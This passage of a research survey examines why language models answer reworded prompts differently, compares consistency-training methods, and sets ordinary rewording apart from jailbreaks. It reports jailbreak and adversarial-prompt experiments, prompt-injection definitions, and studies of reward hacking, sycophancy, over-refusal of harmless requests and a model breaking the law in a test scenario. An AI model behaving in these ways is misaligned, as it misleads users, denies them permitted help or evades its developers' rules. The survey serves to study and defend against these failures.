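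Rare words sometimes improved accuracy. An instruction-tuned version of OPT-30B classified film reviews correctly 93 per cent of the time when the prompt used the word "appraisals", compared with 89 per cent when it used "reviews", the usual word in its training prompts. Some of the other edits are less convincing because they change the meaning of the prompt, as when "Do you find this movie review positive?" becomes "Must you find this movie review positive?".

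*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. GPT-4o-mini rewrote GSM8K problems in common and in uncommon words, and three annotators had to agree that the meaning was the same. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Uncommon words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 |

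The gain of about eight points is consistent enough to take seriously, but it could come from simplicity as much as from familiarity. The rewriting prompt specified "more common, simpler words" for one version and "less common, more complex words" for the other. *FamiCom* (2024) reports that familiarity alone predicts performance less well on complex reasoning, and that prompts work best when they are both familiar and simple.

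Familiar wording may also matter in the answer options. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), replacing the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 per cent in a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14 per cent in two larger ones. The paper concludes that the models had learned many of the answers but not in the benchmark's wording.

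The comparison favours the correct option, though, because the wrong ones keep their original wording. A model that scores every text at random would pick the correct option out of four 25 per cent of the time. If the correct option gets the best of three independent scores while each wrong option gets one, the same model would be right $3/6=50$ per cent of the time, because three of the six scores belong to the correct option. Using the best paraphrase of each wrong option too would be a fairer test.

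### Prompts grouped by form

Liu and Chu's experiment lacks a comparison with prompts that look alike but mean different things. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) includes one. The models in that study chose actions in a text game about household tasks. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, the surroundings and an inventory in one of four forms: a plain list, the same list in another order, a version with tags like a web page's, or ordinary prose.

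They compared hidden states by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two states point the same way.

| Model | Different situations, same form | Same situation, different forms |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A prompt's form affected the hidden state more than its content did. It also affected behaviour. When Aissi and colleagues trained the models on the plain list alone, success in the household game fell by over 30 percentage points on the prose version.

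A model can still keep track of the content when its states for different situations have a cosine of 0.99. After training, both Flan-T5 models completed over 90 per cent of the household tasks with the plain list, though these states were still almost parallel. The small differences between them must have been enough for the models to pick the right action.

The experiment also can't show which part of the form matters. The four versions differ in wording, order, punctuation and sentence structure, so shared words may not be what draws prompts together. And these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

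### Wording as evidence of what the user wants

A change in wording may also be informative. People choose their words for reasons, and a model trained on their writing could learn to infer the situation from the wording. Wang and colleagues describe this with a Bayesian formula. In a simplified version, $z$ is a possible situation and the model averages over all of them:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_z P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},z)\,P(z\mid\text{prompt}).$$

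In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, five of the kiwis were small. Suppose a model would answer 190 with a probability of 95 per cent if the problem came from a test with trick questions, and 30 per cent if it came from someone who mentions only what matters. If the two sources seem equally likely, the model answers 190 with a probability of 62.5 per cent. If the wording lowers the chance of a trick question to 20 per cent, that probability drops to 43 per cent and 185 becomes the more likely answer. These numbers are invented, but ChatGPT did answer 190 when told that the question came from an intelligence test.

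Wang and colleagues tested the idea by introducing their unrelated passages as captions "possibly related to the image". On one benchmark, this raised the share of flipped answers in Qwen2-VL-7B from 4.3 to 42.0 per cent, with almost all flips going from "yes" to "no". The model apparently treated a passage that didn't match the picture as evidence against whatever the question asked about. The share rose much less in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 9.0 to 9.8 per cent, and in InternVL3, from 7.8 to 7.9 per cent.

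Attention could explain the same results more simply. Any added text leaves less attention for the image and the question, and Wang and colleagues show that this alone could produce the straight line they found. The sentence about the caption may just have drawn more attention to the passage. They call the Bayesian interpretation plausible but don't claim to have proved it.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, likewise argue that a prompt affects how a model interprets its task. They gave three small open models the same pairs of sentences, with instructions that emphasised agreement, contradiction or missing information, and the models' judgements changed. But they varied the emphasis deliberately, so a person might well have answered differently too. The experiment supports the general idea more than it explains why models are sensitive to changes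 that aren't meant to affect the answer.

There is less evidence that models infer who is asking. In the clearest case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, and descriptions of the model's internal activity before it replied presented the user as a non-native speaker. The experiments on patient messages can't separate the effect of a model's impression of the patient from the effect of the medical details.

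### Matching explanations to changes

No single explanation covers every kind of change. Near-ties between possible answers matter for all of them, because they determine how large a shift is needed to change the output. The table therefore lists near-ties only where a test directly supports them.

| Change | Best-supported explanation | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layout or template | A shift in what the model is likely to write next, which log-likelihood scoring exaggerates | Tests of hidden states in large models, with marks for written replies |
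| Rewording | Near-ties, and familiar wording on some tasks | A test that varies how common the words are but not how simple |
| Typing errors | Broken-up words and lost letters, with most flips in near-ties | How much each contributes, especially in commercial models |
| Irrelevant sentence | The model treats the sentence as relevant | People's answers to the disputed problems |
| Mixed languages | Weaker performance in one of the languages | The cause of the extra loss from mixing in the largest models |
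| Reply in the wrong language | Unbalanced or faulty training data, with near-ties for stray words | Why newer models avoid English when a prompt mixes languages |
| Tone of a patient's message | None well supported; the model may take tone as evidence about the patient | A test that changes the tone but adds no content |
| Latin letters instead of the usual script | None well supported; unfamiliar tokens are one candidate | A test that changes the script but not the spelling habits |

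## Training a model to answer every wording alike

Developers can try to reduce prompt sensitivity by training a model on several wordings of each question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from July 2026, Frederic Sadrieh compared the main ways of doing this on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. All four were base models, so earlier instruction tuning could not affect the comparison.

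The models trained on 48 datasets, and Sadrieh then tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task, such as deciding whether one text follows from another. Each dataset had 4 to 15 templates, all written by people. Sadrieh checked the templates by hand and removed those that changed the task or left out something needed to solve it.

### Three established methods

Paraphrase training is the simplest method. The model is trained on each question in several templates, usually in random order, and learns to give the right answer to each. This method does not reward the model for treating the templates alike.

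Consistency training adds a penalty when two wordings of a question lead to different probabilities. Sadrieh tested a version called PPCL. Let $p$ and $q$ be the model's token probabilities under the two wordings, averaged over the answer, and let $m=(p+q)/2$. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

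The penalty is zero when the model gives the same probabilities under both wordings. If it gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% under one wording, and 40% and 60% under the other, the penalty is 0.086.

Contrastive training works on the hidden states instead. The version in the thesis, CoIN, compares a question with the same question in another template and with a different question in two templates, one of which is the first question's own. If $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the two versions of the same question and $s^-$ the similarity to each version of the different question, the model is penalised by

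$$-\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum e^{s^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The penalty falls as the hidden states group by meaning instead of by form. Aissi and colleagues had found that models group prompts by form unless they are trained otherwise.

### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh also developed a method that changes how the model learns from each wording. At every training step, a program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing in which direction and how strongly to adjust each parameter. When a batch contains several wordings, ordinary training averages their gradients.

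In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave gradients of opposite sign for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging the gradients across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth. For example, if three wordings give gradients of 5, 4 and −1 for one parameter, their average size is $(5+4+1)/3=3.33$, but their average is $(5+4-1)/3=2.67$, 20 per cent less.

At least two of the five wordings disagreed for 57 per cent of the parameters, far fewer than the 94 per cent expected by chance. That is the share, $1-2\times(1/2)^5$, if each wording pushed up or down at random. Losing a fifth of the gradient isn't necessarily harmful, because averaging mainly cancels what is specific to one wording, and a model that is supposed to ignore wording may not need it.

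Sadrieh's main merging method, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each wording.
2. Set the smallest fifth of the numbers in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up what remains. The sign of the total decides the direction.
4. Average only the numbers with that sign.

In the example, the total is 8, so the method leaves out the −1 and averages the other two numbers, which gives $(5+4)/2=4.5$. A variant, Prompt-DARE, sets a random fifth of the numbers to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

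### Accuracy and stability

The table shows each model's score on the new tasks, with the per-example variance in brackets. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. The variance measures how much the score on a single example changes between templates. An example that is fully right under half of the templates and fully wrong under the rest has a variance of 0.25. The variance excludes examples that the model fails under every template.

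| Training method | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 48.1 (0.149) | 52.1 (0.133) | 63.8 (0.036) | 58.5 (0.033) |
| Paraphrases, shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 54.8 (0.124) | 65.8 (0.031) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| Paraphrases, all versions of a question in one batch | 50.4 (0.119) | 54.7 (0.111) | 64.0 (0.034) | 56.1 (0.034) |
| Consistency (PPCL) | 52.1 (0.124) | 51.1 (0.143) | 65.5 (0.022) | 56.9 (0.036) |
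| Contrastive (CoIN) | 51.0 (0.119) | 54.5 (0.130) | 64.3 (0.035) | 59.4 (0.030) |
| Gradient merging (Prompt-TIES) | 50.0 (0.067) | 54.1 (0.056) | 64.3 (0.026) | 55.0 (0.034) |

Shuffled paraphrases gave the highest score on three of the four models. On Llama 1B, using one template per batch scored higher, at 54.0.

Gradient merging is best compared with the third row, because both use the same batches. Merging reduced the variance by 44 per cent in Llama 1B and 50 per cent in Qwen 0.6B, and lowered accuracy by only about half a point. The reduction was smaller under two other measures. It was 25 and 35 per cent when counting only examples that the model answered perfectly under at least one template. With log-likelihood scoring, it was 11 per cent for Llama 1B and almost nothing for Qwen 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides changes in what a model writes, so merging may have stabilised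 the written replies more than the model's ranking of the options.

The two larger models gained little or nothing from merging. Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. The thesis suggests that LoRA gradients from different wordings can't be compared number by number. Model size could also be the reason, since both 8B models used LoRA and neither small one did.

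Merging also needs more memory, because the program has to keep a gradient for every wording. For a model with 1 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, five wordings raise the memory for gradients from 2 to 10 gigabytes.

### Gains that did not transfer

Much of the benefit of paraphrase training was limited to familiar templates. Training on shuffled paraphrases raised Llama 1B's score from 58.1 to 70.5 on new questions from the training tasks, asked in the training templates. On new tasks with new templates, the gain was 4 points instead of 12.

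In a companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) checked whether the gain came simply from more training. Models trained for longer on a single template still did worse than models trained on several. But across all the methods they tested, the difference between scores on the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of the average score.

Consistency training with PPCL transferred poorly to new tasks, except on Llama 8B, where it gave the lowest variance of any method and almost the highest score. On both Llama models, PPCL produced the most similar probabilities across wordings of any method on the training tasks, but not on new ones. On both Qwen models, it scored below single-template training.

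Contrastive training failed for a different reason. CoIN compares hidden states at the end of the correct answer, which is part of the training text. It separated questions by meaning very well there, but at the end of the prompt, which is all a model has when it starts answering in actual use, the separation was about the same as with other methods or worse.

Sadrieh then applied the contrastive penalty at the end of the prompt. The hidden states there now grouped strongly by meaning, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in Llama 1B and 4.4 in Qwen 0.6B, and the variance did not improve. If models were prompt-sensitive mainly because their hidden states group prompts by form, this regrouping should have helped, so the result is evidence against that explanation.

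### Remedies at the time of use

Other remedies leave the model unchanged. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews three kinds but doesn't test them.

Calibration corrects a model's bias towards certain answers. In one version, the user replaces the input text with "N/A" to see which answer the model prefers. Suppose the model gives "positive" 70 per cent and "negative" 30 per cent for "N/A", and 60 and 40 per cent for a real review. Dividing the second pair by the first gives $0.60/0.70=0.86$ and $0.40/0.30=1.33$, so the corrected answer is "negative". This takes only a few extra requests, but the user needs access to the model's probabilities and has to repeat the process for each new setting.

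A user can also ask a question in several wordings and combine the answers. If each of five wordings gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, independently, a majority vote would be right 84 per cent of the time. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a model tends to answer a hard question wrongly under several wordings. Using five wordings for every question also takes five times as much computation. A second pass only for uncertain cases, as Khullar and colleagues used for patient messages, takes less.

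The third remedy is to search for a better prompt, for example by replacing one word at a time and keeping the changes that help on a set of test questions. The search takes many requests to the model and has to be repeated when the task changes. Sadrieh also found that more than half of the variability comes from templates suiting some examples and not others, which limits how much any single prompt can help.

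Adding solved examples to the prompt can work about as well as training if the base model is already strong. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that four examples raised Qwen3 8B's average score to 66.0, compared with 63.4 after training on one template and 67.3 after the best training on several. Llama 1B scored only 19.2 with examples, compared with 47.9 after training on one template.

Training is done only once, but examples make every prompt longer, so the cheaper choice depends on how often people use the model. If training costs $500 and the examples add a tenth of a cent to every request, training becomes cheaper after 500,000 requests.

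### Optimising self-consistency directly

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make consistency a training goal in its own right. Ordinary training marks each answer separately, so it can't penalise a model for contradicting itself. They propose a function $\phi$ that looks at two questions and their answers together. For paraphrases, $\phi$ is −1 if the questions mean the same but the answers differ, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

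$$\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary goal, such as giving correct answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. A language model could judge whether two questions mean the same.

The ordinary goal has to stay because a model can be consistent and still useless. For example, a model that replies "I can't say" to everything never contradicts itself. Too much weight on consistency can also reward wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under five of six wordings. Five of the 15 pairs of answers disagree, so its average $\phi$ is −1/3, while a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets 0. With accuracy as the ordinary goal, the first model has a total of $5/6-\lambda/3$ and the second has 0, so training would favour the second if $\lambda$ is above 2.5.

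Pres and colleagues hope that training for consistency in general would carry over to new kinds of question, as instruction tuning does, but they report no experiment that shows this. PPCL trains models in much the same way and its effect did not transfer, which is a reason to doubt that hope. However, Sadrieh tested only one such method, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Consistent errors and lost distinctions

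In a small test, gradient merging made a model consistently wrong on one question. Sadrieh tested Llama 1B trained with Prompt-TIES on six questions that the paraphrase-trained version had answered especially inconsistently. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer under all seven templates for four of the questions, and three of those answers were right. The remaining one of these four asked for the likely effect of a couple getting engaged, and the model always chose "They took some time apart" over "They planned a wedding". The paraphrase-trained model had answered that question correctly under three of the seven templates.

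Across the six questions, correct answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42, so the new consistency helped more than it hurt. But Sadrieh picked these questions because the first model was unstable on them, so almost any other model would probably have looked more stable. The variance measure can also miss this kind of harm, because a question drops out of the calculation if the model sometimes got it right before training and always gets it wrong afterward. Anyone using the measure should therefore check accuracy too.

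Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 open models that they had deliberately given one of four faults. One was sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Another was reward hacking, or getting a high mark without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes only the known tests.

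Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63 per cent of runs but sycophancy in only 25 per cent. One method, which trains a model to have similar internal activity for prompts with and without a misleading cue, lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised the rate of sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking was easy to disrupt because it took many forms, while the sycophantic replies were nearly all alike.

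The result may matter less for models that people use, because sycophancy rose by 20 points in the base Llama models but did not change on average in those that already had instruction tuning. Some of the reduction in reward hacking came from training the models on their own replies, without any test of consistency. That training alone did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the consistency methods caused the increase.

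A model trained to ignore wording might also ignore differences that matter. The risk is greatest when the two wordings in a training pair differ in meaning. If a program treats "which city" and "which geographical location" as equivalent, the model learns that a less specific answer will do. If the program overlooks a missing "not", the model learns to answer a question and its negation alike, which is worse. Sadrieh checked the templates by hand, but a developer who generates millions of paraphrases would have to rely on another model's judgement.

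Including pairs of prompts that should receive different answers would reduce this risk. CoIN already contrasts different questions in the same template, and Pres and colleagues propose a similar rule for facts, under which a model that accepts a statement must reject any statement that contradicts it. To test whether a model has lost these distinctions, researchers could change one important word in a prompt, such as "safe" to "unsafe", and count how often the answer changes as it should. Sadrieh's comparison includes no such test, so it doesn't show whether the more stable models had become less responsive to small changes of meaning.

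## How accidental sensitivity differs from a jailbreak attack

A jailbreak is deliberate, though it can look like an extreme case of prompt sensitivity because it also works by changing the words around a request. Before chatbots were common, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separated intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones, such as an image classifier's trouble with tilted or noisy pictures. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise defines misuse attacks, which include jailbreaks, as deliberate attempts to get around restrictions set by a system's owner.

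Intent alone doesn't settle every case, so it helps to ask four questions:

1. What does the writer want from the model?
2. Did someone find the input by searching for failures?
3. Is a failure a wrong or irrelevant answer, or one that the developer forbids?
4. Should a tester measure the average over many wordings or the worst case?

| Question | Ordinary rewording | Worst-case search for wrong answers | Jailbreak |
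|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A good answer | A wording that makes the model fail | A forbidden answer |
| Search for failures | No | Yes | Usually |
| Failure | Wrong or irrelevant answer | Wrong or irrelevant answer | Forbidden answer |
| What to measure | Average | Worst case | Worst case |

### Why one defence may not help with both

An ordinary user usually sends one wording, while an attacker can try hundreds and needs only one to work. If a share $p$ of wordings gets past a refusal and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

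$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each wording has a probability $p=0.02$ of success, an attacker who tries 300 wordings succeeds at least once 99.8 per cent of the time. Halving $p$ to 0.01 only lowers this to 95 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, and an attacker can learn from the ones that fail.

A model's worst-case score can be far below its average even without an attacker. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, a 2024 benchmark of equivalent requests, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4 per cent with the worst wordings and 54.9 per cent with the best. The paper found no shortcut for identifying the worst wording. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the worst wording tends to be further from the original in the model's hidden states than a typical paraphrase is, which is a partial clue for identifying it.

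The two problems also affect different requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that jailbreaks concern only requests for objectionable content, whereas a rewording can spoil the answer to any question. A filter that recognises known jailbreak texts doesn't help when rewording a trivia question leads to a wrong answer. Similarly, a spell-checker may repair a typing error, but it can't stop a jailbreak that contains no spelling mistakes.

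A defence against jailbreaks can make a model's answers to ordinary questions worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tested one defence on benchmarks including PIQA and OpenbookQA, and scores tended to fall as the defence became stronger.

### PromptBench and the search for wrong answers

PromptBench, from 2023, is a deliberate search for failures that does not seek forbidden content. Its paper now has a different title, and a later software library, *PromptBench* (2023), uses the old name. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, took instructions that worked well and had programs look for edits that made models fail. If $P$ is the instruction, $\delta$ an edit from the permitted set $\mathcal C$, and $x$ a text with correct answer $y$, the goal is

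$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal C}\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $L$ is larger when its answer is worse. Finding one harmful edit took about 100 passes through a dataset on average.

The drops are relative, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent accuracy counts as 25 per cent. On average across 13 datasets, replacing words with similar ones lowered scores by 31 or 33 per cent, depending on which program made the changes. Typing errors lowered them by 17 or 21 per cent, and adding irrelevant text at the end lowered them by 11 or 12 per cent.

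Vicuna-13B's scores fell by 69 per cent on average, ChatGPT's by 18 per cent and GPT-4's by 8 per cent. But searching for edits that harmed GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the researchers tested it with the edits they had found for ChatGPT. Edits found for one model often did little harm to others. For example, the edits that the strongest word-replacement program found for ChatGPT lowered the scores of UL2, an open model from Google, by only 8 per cent. GPT-4's small loss may therefore be a poor guide to how it would cope with edits chosen specifically to harm it.

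Zhu, Wang and colleagues say they wanted to imitate users' mistakes, and at least 85 per cent of the people they asked found the edited prompts acceptable. However, users don't choose the typing errors that reduce performance most, and few would end a request with "and true is true" repeated five times. The drops in performance show how badly a model can fail under these edits, but they are larger than an ordinary user should expect.

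### Small edits and jailbreak texts on the same tasks

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, compared small edits, output formats and four known jailbreak texts on the same 11 harmless tasks, such as judging whether a tweet was sarcastic or a comment was toxic. Some researchers add jailbreak texts when they use a model to label hate speech, because the model might otherwise refuse. ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and three Llama 2 models each gave 11,000 answers per version of the prompt, at temperature zero.

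The table shows accuracy in per cent. Every prompt asked for the answer as a Python list, except in the rows that name another format.

| Version of the prompt | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Python list, no other change | 78.6 | 65.0 |
| Space at the end | 78.4 | not tested |
| "Thank you" at the end | 78.0 | 64.4 |
| Question turned into a command | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| JSON format | 78.5 | 68.8 |
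| XML format | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| No set format | 79.6 | 65.2 |
| Jailbreak text A | 6.3 | 55.0 |
| Jailbreak text B | 4.1 | 45.0 |
| Jailbreak text C | 60.4 | 18.0 |
| Jailbreak text D | 67.1 | 56.5 |

Adding a space at the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. Specifying an output format changed at least 10 per cent of answers, and the jailbreak texts changed more than 2,500 of ChatGPT's answers.

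Texts A and B lowered accuracy so much because ChatGPT refused about 90 per cent of the questions, although all were harmless. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained it to reject these particular texts. Refusals can't explain the losses of 18 points with C and 11.5 with D, since ChatGPT refused less than 3 per cent of the time. These texts add instructions, and C asks for extreme replies, so some wrong labels may come from the model following them. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of wording the way adding a space does.

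Small edits and jailbreak texts also affected different comments. At least 100 people had labelled each comment in the toxicity task. In ChatGPT, small edits changed the answer slightly more often on comments that people disagreed about (a correlation of 0.12 between disagreement and changed answers), as would be expected if these were near-ties. Jailbreak texts changed the answer more often on comments that people agreed about (a correlation of −0.38). Llama-2-70B showed the same contrast, but the two smaller Llama models did not, so this is only weak evidence that the two effects have separate causes.

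Cohen reports in *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* that Salinas also suggested adding a greeting may steer a model towards what it learned from forums where people often greet each other. Nobody tested this in the experiment.

### Harmless questions that a model refuses

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program but would explain how to "stop" it. The user has no bad intent and was not looking for a failure, and the developer does not forbid the answer. This is accidental sensitivity under the four questions, even though the developer's own defence against misuse may have caused it. The right measure is the average over ordinary wordings.

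*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains how a model can come to refuse harmless questions. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model also learns to associate the harmless parts of those requests with refusing. Harmless questions that a model refused had hidden states closer to these cues than harmless questions it accepted did.

The form of the training replies also affects how sensitive a model is to wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on replies that open with a stock refusal to training on replies that only explain the problem. Models trained on the stock openings reacted more strongly to single risky words. Even a neutral stock opening led to more mistaken refusals than an explanation alone.

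In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how single words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, replaced one word with a synonym, and had a separate judge check that the meaning stayed the same. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

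The researchers looked for the word that most influenced each refusal, so a user who reworded a question at random would probably see a smaller effect. They also added offensive or violent terms to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This is less clearly a mistake than refusing because of a synonym, since a human reader might also wonder why the word was there.

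Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested paraphrases of whole prompts. Their dataset, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts, made from 2,000 originals with five paraphrases each. Llama 2 13B refused 62 per cent of the prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo 6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 4 per cent. Automatic classifiers checked that the prompts were harmless but accepted those with medium risk scores, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

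Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused 4.7 per cent of prompts, but Anonto and colleagues classed 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals as severely inconsistent with prompts it had accepted, compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's. Their inconsistency score is hard to interpret because it rises as the tokens of the refused and accepted prompts become less alike. A refusal that depends on one word is the clearest kind of inconsistency, but it could get a low score. A more direct measure would be how often a model accepts one paraphrase of a question and refuses another.

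Refusals can also depend on how firmly a prompt asks for an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt did not require a label, Llama-2-13B refused 74 per cent of the time and Gemma-2-9B 40 per cent.

### An innocent question in two languages

Mazumder and Anil write in their October 2026 survey that mixing languages in a prompt (code-switching) can weaken a model's refusals. A model might answer a bilingual cleaner who asks in mixed Hindi and English which household products are dangerous to combine, even though it would refuse the same question in English.

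The cleaner wants safety advice and did not search for a way around a refusal, so this is not a jailbreak. Which reply is the failure depends on the developer's policy. If the developer wants models to give such advice, the English refusal is the mistake. If the developer forbids it, the mixed-language answer is an accidental safety failure that someone else could exploit. In that case, the developer needs to know how often ordinary bilingual users receive such answers and how bad the worst case is, and an accuracy test on mixed-language questions would measure neither.

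Models can also do something forbidden after a harmless change within one language. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* describes a test scenario in which a model can break the law. How often it did so varied by 45 percentage points across versions that changed details such as the company's name, for example from "Phoenix Asset Management" to "Meridian Partners". Repeated runs of the unchanged scenario varied much less, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Nobody in the scenario was trying to get around a restriction, but the model still behaved in a way that a developer would want to prevent.

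### A jailbreak text pasted by mistake

Suppose a user copies text from a website that promises better answers and pastes it above a request to sort customer reviews, without knowing that the text is a jailbreak. Whether this counts as intentional depends on whether we mean the person who wrote the text or the one who sent it.

NIST calls an attack direct when the attacker is the main user of the system. In an indirect attack, someone else plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. A user who unknowingly sends an attack fits neither description well, because someone else wrote the instructions but they arrive in the user's own message.

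It makes sense to call the text a jailbreak without calling the user an attacker, because the text's author designed it to defeat refusals. The model receives the same words whether or not the user knew their purpose, and can't reliably tell which is true. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that an attacker who alters a query sends it through the same channel as any other user and needs no special access.

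The model should ignore the pasted text and sort the reviews. Salinas and Morstatter found that ChatGPT often failed to do this. It refused most harmless tasks under two of the texts and made more mistakes under the other two. The user's intent matters more for what the developer does afterwards. Suspending the account might be reasonable if the user keeps trying to get forbidden answers, but not if they wanted the reviews sorted.

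### One failure or two

Some researchers treat both problems as a failure to behave consistently when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two training methods to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's wrong answer. Both methods train the model to behave on a prompt with added text as it does on the plain prompt.

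One method trains the model to give the same reply to both prompts. The other trains it to have similar internal activity. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activity at token $t$ and layer $l$, the penalty is the average of

$$\big\|h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with added text})-h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here $h^{\text{original}}$ comes from the model before training.

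Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on replies cut the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. The next table gives averages over two jailbreak benchmarks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training method | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same replies | 5.7 | 75.5 |
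| Similar internal activity | 38.1 | 88.3 |

Training on replies, a defence against jailbreaks, made Gemini refuse substantially more of these harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would correct this, but they did not test it. The requests were chosen to look suspicious, so Gemini would probably refuse everyday questions much less often.

Pres and colleagues also put sycophancy and inconsistency between paraphrases in a single framework, with a different rule for each. *Same Question, Different Words* uses adversarial training, a method from research on attacks, to make models more robust to ordinary rewording.

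The view that accidental sensitivity and jailbreaks are the same failure plausibly explains the effect of the pasted text. A model that responded only to the underlying request would sort the reviews and still refuse a harmful request surrounded by the same words. ChatGPT's refusals in the labelling experiment suggest that it had instead learned to recognise certain texts.

But using one method for two problems doesn't show that solving one solves the other. Irpan and colleagues used separate training data for sycophancy and jailbreaks, and neither set consisted of ordinary paraphrases. In Sadrieh's comparison, the benefits of consistency training mostly didn't carry over even to new kinds of ordinary task. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that such training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues matter.

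The two problems probably share a cause, because in both a model can react to familiar words instead of what the user is asking for. For now, developers have better reason to test and treat them separately, and to check that fixing one does not worsen the other. For example, Anonto and colleagues propose testing whether a jailbreak defence makes refusals less consistent across harmless paraphrases.

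Researchers could test the shared-failure view more directly by training one copy of a model only on harmless paraphrases and another only on jailbreaks, then testing both copies on both problems. If each kind of training helped with the other problem without increasing mistaken refusals, the case for a single remedy would be much stronger.
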